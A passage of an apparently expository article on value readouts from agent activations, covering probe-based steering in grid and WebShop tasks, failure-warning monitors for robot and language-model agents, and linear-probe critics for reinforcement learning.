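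In WebShop, the models were right in 49% to 55% of states, about as often as a random choice between two products would be. Some apparent mistakes may be noise, because averages over 40 attempts can rank two equally good products either way.

### Why pushing along the probe direction did little

If the models fail to use value, strengthening it in their activations might improve their choices. Luo and colleagues first changed the activations by the smallest amount that would make the probe output the desired values. This barely affected the models' preferences at any layer. A larger change in the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently.

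The best direction for reading a quantity can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose two activations are

h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n

where *v* is the value and *n* is something unrelated. A probe recovers the value exactly as h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1 in the ordinary course of events, the activations change by (1, 0). Now suppose later layers choose the action using h₁ + h₂. The ordinary change raises this sum by 1. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the sum as it was. The probe would then show a higher value, and the agent would act exactly as before.

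Luo and colleagues designed a method called Natural Value Transport to learn the ordinary change instead. On the grid, they took prompts in which the agent had just discovered an obstacle and made copies in which that square was free. For each pair, they recorded the difference in activations, Δh, and the difference in the probe's four outputs, Δv. In WebShop, each pair consisted of two products on the same page, and Δv was the difference in their average rewards. They then found the matrix B that minimises

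Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where *w* is the weight of each pair and λ discourages large entries in B. To favour an action, they chose a change in value δv and added αBδv to the activations, with α setting the strength. In the two-activation example, this method would find the direction (1, 0). It resembles taking the difference between two means, but it also accounts for how much the value differs within each pair. The edits use few dimensions: at most three on the grid, where only differences between the four values count, and one in WebShop.

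These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random vectors of the same size nor versions in which the researchers scrambled the link between value and activations reproduced this pattern. However, B also captures anything else that changes with value. On the grid, Δh includes the information that a square is blocked, so the edit may work partly by making the model act as if an obstacle were in the way.

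### Steering with the value readout

Luo and colleagues then used the probe during play to identify the better action at each decision, and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. They report success rates for the grid and average rewards for WebShop.

| Task and model | Episodes | Unsteered | Steered | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
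| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

Every result improved, though the gain for GPT-OSS-20B on the grid was only six maps and could be chance. The grid controller also replaced moves off the board or into known obstacles with the valid move the probe ranked highest. Unless the unsteered runs had the same correction, part of the gain came from this rule. Steering left most of the probe's information unused. The probe ranked the best move first in about 98% of the states tested for Qwen2.5-7B, so following it should solve far more than 30% of the maps.

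None of these models has a value head. The researchers computed the values themselves, from shortest paths in one task and from the model's own later play in the other. The experiments therefore show that the activations contain enough information to rank actions better than the model does, but not that the model computes its own estimate of value and then doesn't use it. GPT-OSS-20B also writes some reasoning before it acts, and the probe uses activations from before that reasoning, so the model may not have selected an action by then.

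### Warning of failure

A value readout can be useful even if the agent doesn't act on it. *Progress Probes P²* uses one to detect when the robot policy π₀.₅ is going wrong. Its probe learns from successful attempts to predict the fraction of the task that remains, ζ, which is closely related to value when the reward comes at the end. During a new attempt, the warning score at step *t* is

ζ − (1 − t/μ)

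where μ is the average length of a successful attempt. The score rises when the robot falls behind schedule. In simulation, the highest score in each attempt separated failures from successes with an accuracy of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the monitor caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

Part of this accuracy may come from elapsed time. If a successful attempt usually takes 100 steps and a failing one continues to step 200, the score at step 200 is at least 1 for any non-negative ζ. Comparing the probe with a simple step counter would show how much the activations add. On a real robot arm, the accuracy for single moments ranged from 0.92 for moving a bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The coffee bean estimate is based on only 20 attempts and seems unstable, since it was 0.84 when the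 probes were trained only on other tasks.

Monitors can also score well by recognising hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 10% of attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A monitor that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones would score 0.90 overall, but 0.5 among attempts at the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing successful and failed runs on the same software problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task.

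An accurate warning of failure helps only if someone can act on it. Suppose 30% of runs would fail without intervention, and a monitor flags 80% of these and 10% of the runs that would succeed. If intervening rescues a fifth of the flagged failures and ruins 30% of the flagged successes, the success rate rises by only 4.8 − 2.1 = 2.7 percentage points. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) finds that even perfect prediction would add at most 4 to 8 percentage points for the language-model agents it studies, because interrupting a run has drawbacks too. For robots, *RESCUE* (2026) likewise recommends judging monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

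### Finding decisions worth examining

Value can also help identify a few decisions to examine in a long episode. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes measures that treat a decision as critical if the best and worst actions differ greatly in value or probability. It warns that these measures can miss critical decisions and flag unimportant ones. For example, a policy may be almost certain to take one of two equally good actions, which makes the choice look important when it isn't.

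*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines the value at each step as the probability that the agent would succeed if it resumed from there, rather than reading value from activations. If an action cuts this probability from 80% to 25% in a deterministic environment, the action was 55 percentage points worse than the agent's average behaviour at that step. This identifies the choice that led to failure but doesn't explain why the agent made it. These values could also be used to check a value probe, since they measure how often the agent goes on to succeed.

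States where value and action disagree are good candidates for closer study, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. In the tic-tac-toe positions, the policy was right and the value wrong, while the reverse was nearly always true on the language models' grid. At the CoinRun wall, neither the actor nor the critic was tracking the coin.

### Serving as a critic in training

A value readout is most clearly useful in training, where it has to predict rewards but doesn't have to explain anything. When language models learn from problems with checkable answers, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus a baseline, ideally the model's expected reward on that problem. PPO gets this baseline from a separate critic, which is usually as large as the model. Shan, Zhong and colleagues note in *Bringing Value Models Back* that developers often avoid such critics because they are hard to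 train reliably. A common alternative is to average the rewards of several answers to the same problem, but then each batch has room for fewer different problems.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a linear probe that takes the model's own activations and a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next word. They retrained the probe throughout training so that it kept up with the changing model.

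The baseline for an answer must not depend on that answer. If a probe could predict each answer's reward perfectly from the answer's own activations, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues therefore generate two answers to each problem and use the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other. For example, if both predictions are 0.6 and only one answer is right, the right answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.6.

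Across 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.10 after this training, compared with 56.75 for DAPO, which averages the rewards of eight answers. Using the other answer's reward as the baseline, without a probe, gave 56.42. In a separate test on mathematics, the probe method scored 50.1, compared with 49.3 for PPO with a full-size critic. Predicting each baseline from the same answer's activations lowered the score to 40.7. The probe estimates one value per problem, so it can help estimate how hard a problem is for the model, but it can't identify which step of an answer earned the reward.
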